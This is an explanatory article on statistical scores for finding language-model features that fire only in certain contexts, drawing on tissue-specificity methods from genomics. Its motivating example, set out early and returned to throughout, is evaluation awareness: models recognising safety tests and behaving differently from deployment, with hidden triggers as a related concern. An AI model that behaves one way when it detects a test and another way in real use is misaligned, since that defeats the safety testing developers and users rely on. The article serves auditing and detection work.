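# Statistical methods for finding features that fire only in specific contexts

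## Context-specific features and the comparison with tissue-specific genes

In a language model, a context-specific feature is an internal component that is active on one kind of input and mostly inactive on the rest. One component might fire only on Korean text, another only while the model plays a character or after a particular phrase appears in the prompt. A large model has millions of components, so researchers need statistical methods to score every component, rank the scores, and decide how far down the ranking the results can be trusted. Biologists have used a similar approach for more than twenty years, ranking genes by how concentrated their activity is in one tissue.

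The question matters most in practice for safety testing. Developers test a model before release and expect it to treat real users much as it treated the testers. It won't if it recognises tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently during them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on the test. The same study trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal states of six models. In every model, the probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation).

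A probe of this kind shows that the information is somewhere in the model, but not which features are active in tests and silent in real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) made an exploratory attempt to find such features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, a small Google model, by comparing each feature's mean activation on test and deployment prompts. Most of the features with large differences tracked formatting. A difference of means is also a poor guide to specificity. For example, feature 134 averaged 42.1 on test prompts and 36.1 on deployment prompts, while feature 15800 averaged 6.15 and 1.30. Feature 134 ranks higher because its difference is larger, even though it is nearly as active in deployment as in tests and feature 15800 is almost five times as active in tests.

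### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one element of a hidden layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count a neuron as active on a token when its output exceeds zero. The versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 they examined each have between about 352,000 and 2.29 million neurons.

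*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make context-specific components hard to find. In this example, the neuron's activity on the other three kinds of text hides the fact that part of its response is specific to Korean.

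The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Each direction is a particular combination of many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and the small overlaps between them do little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

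A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

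x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is feature i's direction, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the feature activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest activations for each token. The set of features is called the dictionary. Here "feature" means one of the fᵢ, which ideally stands for one concept, and "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

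In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million features were alive, meaning that they fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The average live feature therefore fires on fewer than one token in 40,000. A table of firing counts from such a dictionary consists mostly of zeros, and a typical feature's count is reliable only with a great deal of text.

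Features seem to be cleaner units than neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron, since for 82 percent of those they checked, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measured how far apart a unit's activations are on text about different concepts, and found that SAE features separated the concepts better than the model's own neurons on all five datasets.

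### Tissue-specific and housekeeping genes

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, but a liver cell differs from a muscle cell because it uses different ones. A cell expresses a gene when it copies the gene into RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein, and the amount of RNA is the gene's expression level. Laboratories measure expression for thousands of genes at once, with microarrays or by sequencing the RNA. Measuring a set of tissues produces a table with one row per gene and one column per tissue.

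Housekeeping genes serve functions that every cell needs, and their rows have high, fairly even entries across tissues. A tissue-specific gene has one or a few high entries and little expression elsewhere. *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* (Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi, 2016) compared nine ways of scoring the rows, and under all nine, most genes scored near one of these two extremes.

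The definition leaves open whether specificity depends on how many tissues express a gene at all or on how evenly they express it. *Promoter features related to tissue specificity as measured by Shannon entropy* (Schug, Schuller and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes these two measures, which can disagree. In the paper's data for 27 human tissues, the gene for glycoprotein 2 measured between 250 and 1,000 units in every tissue except the pancreas, where it measured 34,183. Because every tissue expresses the gene, a count of tissues would class it with the housekeeping genes. But the pancreas accounts for between 57 and 84 percent of its total expression, and the paper's entropy score marks it as specific.

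Schug and colleagues found that 67 percent of human genes had expression that depended on the tissue, even after a generous allowance for random variation, but very few were confined to two or three tissues. Differing between tissues is therefore a much weaker property than being specific to one. They also distinguish overall specificity, which is concentration in any few tissues, from categorical specificity, which is concentration in one named tissue. Searching for test-only features means looking for categorical specificity.

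### How the terms correspond

| Genomics | Language models |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature (or neuron) |
| Tissue | Context: a labelled class of inputs, such as safety tests or real user chats |
| Expression level | Activation |
| Biological replicate | Independent document |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. A biological replicate is a sample from another animal or person. Measuring the same sample ten times gives a better reading of that sample but no new information about how individuals vary. Tokens from one document are similar to these repeated measurements because they share a topic, an author and a format, so a feature that fires on one will often fire on many. Ten thousand tokens from five documents are closer to five observations than to ten thousand, and treating them as ten thousand independent observations is pseudoreplication. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi average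 the replicates within each tissue before computing any score.

One study has already connected the two fields. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two neural networks that model gene activity in single cells, then tested each feature for enrichment, meaning more activity than chance would explain, in 56 cell types. In one layer of the network called scGPT, 2,028 of 2,048 features passed for at least one cell type after a correction for the number of tests. Because 99 percent of features pass, this test can't pick out the specific ones. As with genes, reliable differences between contexts are common, so specificity needs a stricter measure.

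### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

"This feature is specific to tests" can mean that the feature fires whenever there is a test, or that there is a test whenever the feature fires. The first claim is about P(fires | test) and the second is about P(test | fires), and a feature can score high on either one and low on the other. The invented counts below are for 1,000 test documents and 1,000 chats with real users.

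| | Tests where it fires | Chats where it fires | P(fires, given a test) | P(test, given that it fires) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 900 | 600 | 90% | 60% |
| Feature B | 48 | 2 | 4.8% | 96% |

Feature A fires on nearly every test, but it also fires on most chats, so its firing is weak evidence of a test. When feature B fires, the document is almost certainly a test, but B fires on only 48 of 1,000 tests. Most specificity rankings would put B far above A. That suits someone who wants an alarm with few false positives. It is much less suitable for someone who hopes to remove a model's test-awareness by switching features off, because switching off B would leave 95 percent of the tests untouched. The last column also depends on the mix of documents. With a hundred times as many chats, B's 96 percent would fall to about 19 percent.

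P(fires | context) is the firing rate, measured here as a share of documents. When the context is the one a feature is supposed to mark, the firing rate is also the feature's sensitivity. The terms for P(context | fires) are less settled. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the requirement that the concept be reliably present when the feature is active, which is P(context | fires), and they had more trouble measuring sensitivity. In genomics, a specificity score instead summarises a gene's values across all tissues in one number. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that you can't tell from those texts what the feature misses. For example, a feature may fire only on harmful requests but still miss most of them.

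To find language-specific neurons, Tang and colleagues estimate each neuron's firing rate in each language, then divide each rate by the sum over all languages. By Bayes' rule, this converts the probability that the neuron fires given the language into the probability of the language given that the neuron fires, in a corpus where every language has an equal share. The score is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one or two languages hold nearly all of the total. Because the division removes the overall firing rate, a neuron that fires on one French token in a thousand gets the same perfect score as one that fires on nine in ten, if neither fires in any other language. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a minimum firing rate in at least one language.

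Schug and colleagues computed the same entropy measure for genes in 2005, using expression levels instead of firing rates. They divided a gene's expression level in each tissue by its total across tissues, then took the entropy. There is no evidence that one method came from the other. Tang and colleagues say they were inspired by the brain, in particular Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which support language, and they do not cite the 2005 paper. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, so the two groups could easily have arrived at it independently.

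### Where the comparison weakens

Anatomy defines the tissues used to study tissue-specific genes, but researchers have to draw the boundaries between contexts themselves. "Evaluation" might cover multiple-choice benchmarks, simulated office work and attempts to provoke harmful answers. A single prompt can also belong to several contexts at once, as when a user pastes a French exam question into a chat. Where the boundaries are drawn can change what a feature appears to be specific to. Nayan and colleagues also measured feature 15800 from the Gemma pilot separately by prompt format, and it averaged 12.3 on test prompts written like a benchmark and 0.04 on test prompts written casually. Pooling all the test prompts makes the feature look specific to evaluation in general, although it fires mainly on the ones written like a benchmark.

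Genomics has a milder form of this problem. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi recomputed tissue-specificity scores on 1,000 random subsets of five tissues out of 27. The subsets whose scores agreed best with those from the full set all contained the testis, which has more tissue-specific genes than any other tissue. Every such score depends on which contexts are compared, and Tang and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own score. Studies of test-awareness often compare only two contexts, tests and deployment. A feature that looks test-specific when compared with ordinary chats might fire just as readily on textbook exercises, but researchers would not detect this without textbooks in the sample.

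The other weakness, probably the more serious one, is that a feature exists only relative to a trained dictionary. A gene is a stretch of DNA that exists whether or not anyone measures it, so two laboratories with different instruments can study the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights, and the dictionaries shared just 30 percent of their features. Agreement is better in other settings. Across 96 dictionaries for the older and smaller GPT-2, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs.

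Dictionary size also affects how context-specific a feature looks. In the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A broad "exam" feature that fires both in tests and in chats about schoolwork could split in the same way, and the narrower features might look highly test-specific even though the model has not changed. Some concepts get no feature at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of around a billion live features. Failing to find a test-specific feature is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent tests. Ranking neurons avoids the dependence on dictionary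 size, since a model's neurons are fixed, but it brings back the polysemantic units that made sparse autoencoders attractive.

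## When a feature counts as firing

A specificity score requires a table with one row per feature and one column per context. The raw data contain one number per feature per token, and nearly all of these numbers are zero. Converting them into a table entry such as "fires in 12 percent of test documents" takes several decisions, and the same feature can look specific to tests under one set of decisions but not under another.

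### From tokens to a table

A common procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model and its sparse autoencoder on every document, and record each feature's activation on each token.
2. Pool the token values of a document into one number, usually their maximum, mean or sum.
3. Choose a threshold θ, and count the feature as firing in the document if the pooled value exceeds θ.
4. Average over the documents in each context.

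The entry for feature i and context c is then a firing rate:

rᵢ(c) = (documents in c whose pooled activation exceeds θ) / (all documents in c)

Leaving out step 3 gives the feature's mean pooled activation instead, which keeps the information about strength.

Tang and colleagues leave out step 2. They pool all 100 million tokens of a language and record the share on which a neuron's activation exceeds zero. Pooling gives long documents more weight. Suppose a context has nine documents of 100 tokens and one of 10,000, and a feature fires on half the tokens of the long one and nowhere else. It fires on 46 percent of tokens but in only 10 percent of documents. The share of documents is the better guide to new material, because the feature fired in only one of the ten independent documents.

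Published definitions of firing vary widely. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a document by each feature's maximum activation over its tokens. To compare two collections of text, it uses the share of documents in which the feature is active on more than one token, so a single stray activation doesn't count. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, takes the maximum over tokens and then the mean over prompts, with no threshold. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sums a feature's activations over all tokens and counts it as active if the sum exceeds 1. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses only the final token of a 48-token passage and counts any activation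 above 0.000001. Because of these differences, the studies' firing rates can't be compared with one another.

### One feature, several answers

A hypothetical feature responds strongly to the phrase "select the correct option" and weakly to lists of any kind. Every document has 200 tokens. The feature fires on one token in each test document, with strength 20, and on 40 tokens in each chat, with strength 0.5.

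| How the document is summarised | Test document | Chat | The feature looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation | 20 | 0.5 | strongly test-specific |
| Mean activation | 0.1 | 0.1 | indifferent |
| Any firing above 0 | yes | yes | indifferent |
| Any firing above 1 | yes | no | exclusive to tests |
| Share of tokens with firing | 0.5% | 20% | chat-specific |

A feature's maximum activation in a document shows whether the concept appears clearly anywhere in it, while the mean shows how much of the document's activity the concept accounts for. The maximum is better for finding a feature that recognises a telltale phrase, since averaging over a long document dilutes one strong token almost to nothing. The mean suits properties that run through a whole text, such as its language or tone.

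A weakness of the maximum is that it grows with document length. If a feature fires at random on one token in 1,000, whatever the context, the chance that it fires at least once in a document of n tokens is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for a chat of 100 tokens and 86 percent for a test of 2,000 tokens, so the any-firing rule makes the feature look nine times as common in tests, though its rate per token is the same in both. Real firings cluster, so the effect is usually smaller, but it runs in the same direction. The simplest fix is to cut every document to the same number of tokens before pooling.

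In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested how pooling affects classifiers that recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on either the features active on the last token or each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. Using the maximum gave roughly 100 times as many active features per prompt. It did better on every synthetic dataset, but the last token did better on their "human" dataset. The team describes the work as preliminary and is unsure of the reason, but suggests that the extra features may let the classifier fit quirks of the synthetic prompts. A search for test-specific features runs the same risk, because an accidental difference between two sets of prompts has many more chances to show up in a maximum.

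It is less clear whether to record only that a feature fired or also how strongly. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers given only yes-or-no values for each feature still beat classifiers based on word counts or on the model's last-token state. Keeping the strongest 20 or 50 activations on each token, with their strengths, sometimes did slightly better. For neurons, Tang and colleagues tried replacing firing rates with mean activations, but the neurons this selected were less specific to one language. For example, switching off those selected for Indonesian also made the model worse at Spanish. Firing rates are therefore a reasonable default, but they depend on a threshold, and zero is not obviously a good one.

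### What weak activations mean

With a threshold of zero, the faintest activation counts as firing just as the strongest does. Several studies have compared what faint and strong activations mean, and the faint ones mostly seem to mean something vaguer.

Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about 1,000 activations of each of several features for how well the text matched the feature's supposed meaning. Weaker activations matched less well. For instance, a feature for transit infrastructure also fired weakly on loosely related mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. They also found that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

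Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a clearer case, a transcoder feature in the small model SmolLM2-135M. A transcoder is closely related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a component's output instead of rebuilding its input. They divided the feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups, or deciles. In the top seven deciles, the feature fires inside the documentation strings of Python code. In the bottom three, which hold 30 percent of its firings, it fires in a wider range of text unrelated to code. With a threshold of zero, up to 30 percent of the evidence about this feature could therefore come from unrelated contexts. Raising the threshold to the top of the third decile would remove nearly all of that evidence.

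Weak activations can be meaningful. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people five short texts, four on which a feature fired and one on which it didn't, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The four always came from the same decile of activation strength. Over 56 features, people were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and in the highest deciles they were right 78 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower in the weakest deciles but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75 percent even there. In a second experiment, the feature fired on all five texts, but on one of them at a different strength. A language model could pick out a weak example among strong ones 51 percent of the time, which suggests that the meaning of many features shifts as their activations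 weaken.

A higher threshold therefore increases specificity but misses more firings, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the feature. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a higher threshold likewise leaves a whole dictionary with fewer but more interpretable features. It also suggests that one kind of dictionary may need a lower threshold than the others because its activations are on a different scale, so a threshold taken from one study may not suit another. A more portable rule sets the threshold separately for each feature, for example at the 30th percentile of its non-zero activations pooled across all contexts.

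Quirke and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training dictionaries whose features could only be 0 or 1. The average feature became easier to interpret, but new features appeared that fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. They guess that the information once held in weak activations moved into these new features. They don't recommend the method for most purposes.

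### Thresholds in genomics

Biologists face the same decision when they count how many tissues express a gene. Sequencing yields counts of short RNA fragments (reads). Longer genes yield more reads, and sequencing a sample more deeply yields more reads for every gene. The usual unit, RPKM, corrects for both by dividing a gene's read count by its length in thousands of bases and by the sample's total reads in millions.

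The customary cut-off is 1 RPKM. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi point out that a very low cut-off, such as 0.3, makes most genes look like housekeeping genes, because nearly every tissue contains a trace of nearly every RNA. A very high cut-off is also a problem, because only strongly expressed genes can pass it. The results of simple counting hardly change between 1 and 10 RPKM, which is a better reason to use the 1 RPKM cut-off than custom.

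There is no established range of this kind for the features of language models, but looking for one takes little work. Researchers can reuse the recorded activations to rebuild the table at five or six thresholds and see whether the same features stay at the top. A feature that ranks as test-specific at only one threshold is suspect.

### Taking logarithms

If the table holds strengths instead of firing rates, another decision is whether to take logarithms before computing a specificity score. Biologists usually do, because expression levels are roughly log-normal. Most are small, a few are very large, and their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve.

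Suppose a gene measures 64 in one tissue and 8 in each of seven others. On the raw scale, the first tissue has 64 of 120 units, or 53 percent. In base-2 logarithms the values are 6 and 3, and the first tissue's share falls to 6 of 27, or 22 percent, which is much closer to the 12.5 percent of an evenly expressed gene. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi found this effect throughout their data. Without the log transformation, more genes counted as specific on every score that uses expression levels, and on some scores the group of broadly expressed genes disappeared. The scores also agreed less well between subsets of tissues, and between humans and mice. Many of the additional "specific" genes were therefore probably artifacts of the raw scale. Counting tissues was unaffected, because it uses only whether a gene passes the cut-off.

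Activations in neural networks are skewed too. *From What to How* (2025) correlated the interpretability of each feature in the image model CLIP with its average activation and its firing rate. Both correlations were weak until the researchers took logarithms, which suggests that a few very active features dominate the raw values.

Still, the case for logarithms is weaker here than in genomics. In a sparse autoencoder's weighted sum, an activation of 64 contributes eight times as much as an activation of 8, so the raw scale may be more natural for questions about a feature's effect on the model. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, and most activations are zero. The usual remedy is to add 1 first, but if a dictionary's activations are mostly well below 1, log(1 + x) is almost the same as x and the transformation has little effect. Reporting the ranking on both the raw and log scales is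 safer than relying on either one.

### Activity floors

Even with a sensible threshold, the top of a specificity ranking tends to fill with features that rarely fire. A feature that fires in only one document is perfectly specific to that document's context. If a feature fires in n documents and is equally likely to fire in either of two equally large contexts, the chance that all n documents come from the same context is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in four for three documents and one in 512 for ten. A large dictionary contains many features that fire in only three documents, so thousands of them can get perfect scores by chance.

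The usual protection is to require a minimum level of activity. Tang and colleagues, for example, require a neuron's firing rate to reach the 95th percentile of the rates pooled across all neurons and languages. In the largest LLaMA-2 model this minimum is 0.515, so a neuron has to fire on more than half of the tokens in at least one language. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to newer models.

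Such a floor would eliminate a sparse autoencoder's features, which activate far less than neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) therefore require a feature to be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples in one language. Its firing rate in every other language must also be below half of its highest rate. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met these criteria.

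These thresholds are lower than the one for neurons, but still very demanding. In the dictionaries Andrylie and colleagues used, at most 32 of about 131,000 features can be active on any token, so the average feature fires on no more than about one token in 4,000. The 10 percent threshold is about 400 times that rate. This is defensible for languages, because a French text is all in French and a feature for French can be expected to fire throughout.

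Few other contexts are like that. A trigger may be a phrase of three tokens, so a feature that responds to it perfectly fires on 0.6 percent of the tokens in a 500-token document and fails the 10 percent rule. If nobody knows about the trigger and it appears in one document in 1,000, the feature also fails any floor based on the share of documents. The invented feature B from the previous section, which fired on 4.8 percent of tests and almost never on chats, would also be removed. A floor designed for languages therefore removes the kind of feature that an auditor looking for hidden behaviour most wants to find.

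Genes show the same pattern. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi found that the more specific a gene is, the lower its average expression, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.93 in the sequencing data. This is partly arithmetic, since a gene that is silent in 26 of 27 tissues will have a low average. But specific genes also tended to have lower peak expression. Older microarrays, which are poor at detecting weak expression, missed many tissue-specific genes that sequencing later detected.

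High floors may also favour features that are harder to understand. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, reports that almost no feature in a high-frequency band had a crisp interpretation, and that the researchers redesigned their sample as a result. Frequent features are not always obscure, since those that Andrylie and colleagues found did about as well as ordinary ones on automatic tests of interpretability. However, the automatic description of one of their English features lists idioms, filler words, pronouns, repetitions and much else, so it conveys little more than that the feature fires on English.

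The floor is meant to remove features that fire in too few documents to judge, so a minimum number of documents works better than a minimum rate. A rate of 1 percent could mean one document out of 100 or 1,000 out of 100,000. If the floor is, say, 20 documents, a rare feature can still qualify if researchers collect enough text.

### Filtering before a significance test

Floors can also help with significance testing, though they are easy to misuse there. After scoring the features, researchers usually test whether the differences between contexts could be due to chance. The more features they test, the stricter the correction for multiple testing has to be, so it helps to first remove features with no realistic chance of passing. The *RNA-Seq workflow*, a guide to analysing sequencing data, recommends this for weakly expressed genes, whose counts are too noisy to show a real difference.

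Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) showed in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* that such a filter is legitimate when, for a gene with no real difference between the groups, passing the filter is statistically independent of the result of the later test. A filter on overall activity, computed without the group labels, meets this condition for several standard tests, including the Wilcoxon rank-sum test and, for normally distributed data, the ordinary t-test. A filter on the highest group average doesn't meet it, because it uses the group labels.

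Suppose we have 20 test documents and 20 chats, and consider only features that fire in exactly ten of these 40 documents and have no preference for either kind. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for counts like these, gives a p-value below 0.01 when the ten firings split 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 in either direction. This happens by chance for 0.8 percent of the features, which is within the 1 percent false positive rate that this threshold allows.

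- A filter that keeps every feature firing in at least ten documents overall changes nothing. All of these features pass, and 0.8 percent of them still get a p-value below 0.01.
- A filter that keeps features firing in at least 40 percent of the documents of one context lets through only splits of 8 to 2 or more extreme. About 6.5 percent of the features pass, and 13 percent of those have a p-value below 0.01.

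The second filter has made false alarms about 15 times as common among the features that reach the test, and nothing in the p-values shows it. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) describes how a correction for multiple testing becomes biased if the filter doesn't remove genes without a real difference evenly across the range of p-values. Among the features without a real difference, the filter in the example removes those with large p-values and keeps those with small ones.

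The floors for language-specific units all depend on the language in which the unit fires most, so they are the risky kind. This is harmless when the result is only a ranking, as it is for Tang and colleagues, but becomes a problem when someone computes ordinary p-values afterwards. One remedy is to apply the floor to half of the documents and run the test on the other half. Another is to shuffle the context labels many times and reapply the floor after each shuffle, so that the comparison distribution includes the same selection.

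A filter that ignores the labels can still distort the test that follows. Bourgon and colleagues show that filtering on overall variance does this to the moderated t-test in limma, a popular package for analyzing gene expression, because the test estimates the typical noise from all the genes together and the filter removes those that vary least.

A valid filter can still reduce the number of discoveries. In data on 12,625 genes from 79 leukaemia patients, Bourgon and colleagues increased discoveries by up to 50 percent by first removing genes with low overall variance. Filtering on the overall mean was much less useful, and removing more than a quarter of the genes this way produced fewer discoveries than using no filter. Microarray probes differ in their background brightness, so a low mean was a poor sign that a gene was inactive.

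For yes-or-no firing data, the two filters are nearly the same for rare features, because a feature with overall firing rate r has variance r(1 − r), which is close to r when r is small. The gain from filtering on variance therefore may not carry over to features. The idea of removing only those that could never pass the test still applies. With two equally large contexts, a feature that fires in n documents can't get a p-value much below 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, even if every firing is in the same context. With five documents that is 0.06, so the feature would fail even without a correction for multiple tests. With a million features and the strictest common correction, which divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, a feature must fire in at least 26 documents to pass. Removing features that fire in fewer loses no discoveries under that correction. To reach 26, a feature that fires in one test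 document in 1,000 would need about 26,000 test documents, and as many from the other context.

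## Entropy, tau and the other specificity scores

A specificity score reduces each row of a table of firing rates to one number. Biologists have at least ten such scores. Several of them always rank genes in the same order despite their different formulas, and most of the others do too when there are only two contexts.

Two invented features help to show where the scores differ. The table gives the share of documents on which each feature fires.

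| | Capability tests | Safety tests | Coding help | Casual chat | Translation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Feature D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Feature C fires often in tests and almost never in real use. Feature D is most active in capability tests, but it also fires on a tenth of everything else. A good score for finding test-specific features should rank C above D.

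In the formulas below, n is the number of contexts, xᵢ is the feature's rate in context i, and pᵢ = xᵢ / Σx is that context's share of the total. Feature C's rates add up to 0.80, so its shares are 0.50, 0.4375, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.0125.

### Entropy and Q

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For feature C, the five contexts contribute 0.500, 0.522, 0.133, 0.133 and 0.079 bits, so H = 1.37 bits. Entropy ranges from 0, when all the activity is in one context, to log₂ n, when every context has the same rate. For five contexts, the maximum is 2.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power H converts entropy to an effective number of contexts, which is easier to picture. The effective number is 2.6 for feature C and 4 for feature D, whose entropy is 2.00 bits.

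Schug and colleagues introduced entropy as a specificity score for genes and checked it on 797 housekeeping genes measured in 27 tissues. The average entropy of these genes was 4.6 bits, close to the maximum of 4.75. In a larger comparison, 80 percent of the genes had an entropy of at least 4 bits, which requires expression in at least 16 tissues.

Entropy does not depend on which context has which rate. A feature that fires only in casual chat gets the same perfect score as one that fires only in safety tests. To measure specificity to one named tissue t, Schug and colleagues therefore defined a second score:

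Q = H − log₂ pₜ

The added term is 0 when all the activity is in t and grows without limit as t's share shrinks. A low Q means the gene is specific to t. A gene expressed evenly across n contexts has a Q of 2 log₂ n, which is 4.64 bits for five contexts. Feature C has a Q of 2.37 for capability tests, 2.56 for safety tests and between 6.7 and 7.7 for the three kinds of real use.

The share pₜ alone would be a simpler score, but it is the same for C and D, since capability tests account for half of the total in both. Their Q values differ (2.37 and 3.00) because the other half of D's activity is more spread out. Schug and colleagues wanted this behaviour because, in their view, a gene confined to a few tissues should count as specific to each of them, including those where its expression is not highest.

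### Tau and TSI

Biologists now use tau more than any other score. *Genome-wide midrange transcription profiles reveal expression level relationships in human tissue specification* (2005) introduced it, in a study of 12 human tissues, to describe genes that are neither housekeeping genes nor specific to a single tissue. Tau is the average amount by which the other contexts fall short of the highest one:

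τ = Σ (1 − xᵢ / max(x)) / (n − 1)

Tau runs from 0 for an even feature to 1 for a feature confined to one context. Dividing feature C's rates by its highest rate, 0.40, gives 1, 0.875, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.025. The shortfalls from 1 are 0, 0.125, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.975. They add up to 3.00, and dividing by 4 gives a tau of 0.75. Most gene studies apply the formula to expression levels, but it also works on firing rates. *Evolution of chemosensory tissues and cells across ecologically diverse Drosophilids*, a study of fruit flies, also computed tau from the percentage of cells that express a gene, and the distribution of scores hardly changed.

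The tissue specificity index, TSI, is the largest share:

TSI = max(x) / Σx

For feature C it is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. The literature treats tau and TSI as separate methods, but both depend only on the total and the maximum. Because the relative rates xᵢ / max(x) add up to 1 / TSI, one score can be computed from the other:

τ = (n − 1/TSI) / (n − 1)

For a fixed set of contexts, tau and TSI therefore rank features in the same order. Neither score reflects how often a feature fires in real use. Feature D fires five to ten times as often as feature C, but it has the same maximum and total, so both features get a tau of 0.75 and a TSI of 0.50.

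Real genes show the same ambiguity. *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression* (Golomb, Yoles and colleagues, 2026) calculated tau for 18,234 human genes in 40 tissues. Genes with a tau of up to about 0.5 were expressed in essentially every tissue, so the lower half of the scale reflects how uneven a gene's expression is and gives little information about how many tissues express it. Two genes with a tau of about 0.5 had quite different profiles. ZNF101 was elevated in a few related immune tissues, while DUSP10 was elevated in the liver, pancreas, skeletal muscle and bone marrow.

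Tau also doesn't identify the contexts in which a feature is active. Researchers usually name only the context with the highest value, which would label feature C specific to capability tests and leave out safety tests. *Robust and rigorous identification of tissue-specific genes by statistically extending tau score* (Lüleci and Yılmaz, 2022) also names, for each gene with a tau of at least 0.85, every tissue whose value is above max(x) − zσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the gene's non-zero values and z is a constant fitted to each dataset. In data on 27 tissues, this raised the number of gene-tissue pairs from 2,669 to 3,370. If z were 1, the cut-off for feature C would be about 0.20, and the label would include safety tests.

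### The remaining scores

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. With the rates sorted from lowest to highest, it is

G = (n + 1)/n − 2 Σ (n + 1 − i) xᵢ / (n Σx)

Gini has a maximum of (n − 1)/n, so biologists multiply it by n/(n − 1) to make it run from 0 to 1. The rescaled value is 0.69 for feature C and 0.38 for feature D. Like entropy, Gini depends on every rate in the row, so it separates the two features.

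The simplest method is to count the contexts in which a feature passes a cut-off. If it passes in k of n contexts, its rescaled score is (n − k)/(n − 1). With a cut-off of 5 percent, feature C passes in two contexts and scores 0.75, while D passes in all five and scores 0. Differences in strength above the cut-off don't affect the score. A small change to the cut-off can change it a lot. At 1.5 percent, feature C passes in four contexts and scores 0.25.

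The other scores give a separate value for each context. To compare them with tau, researchers usually take the highest value in the row.

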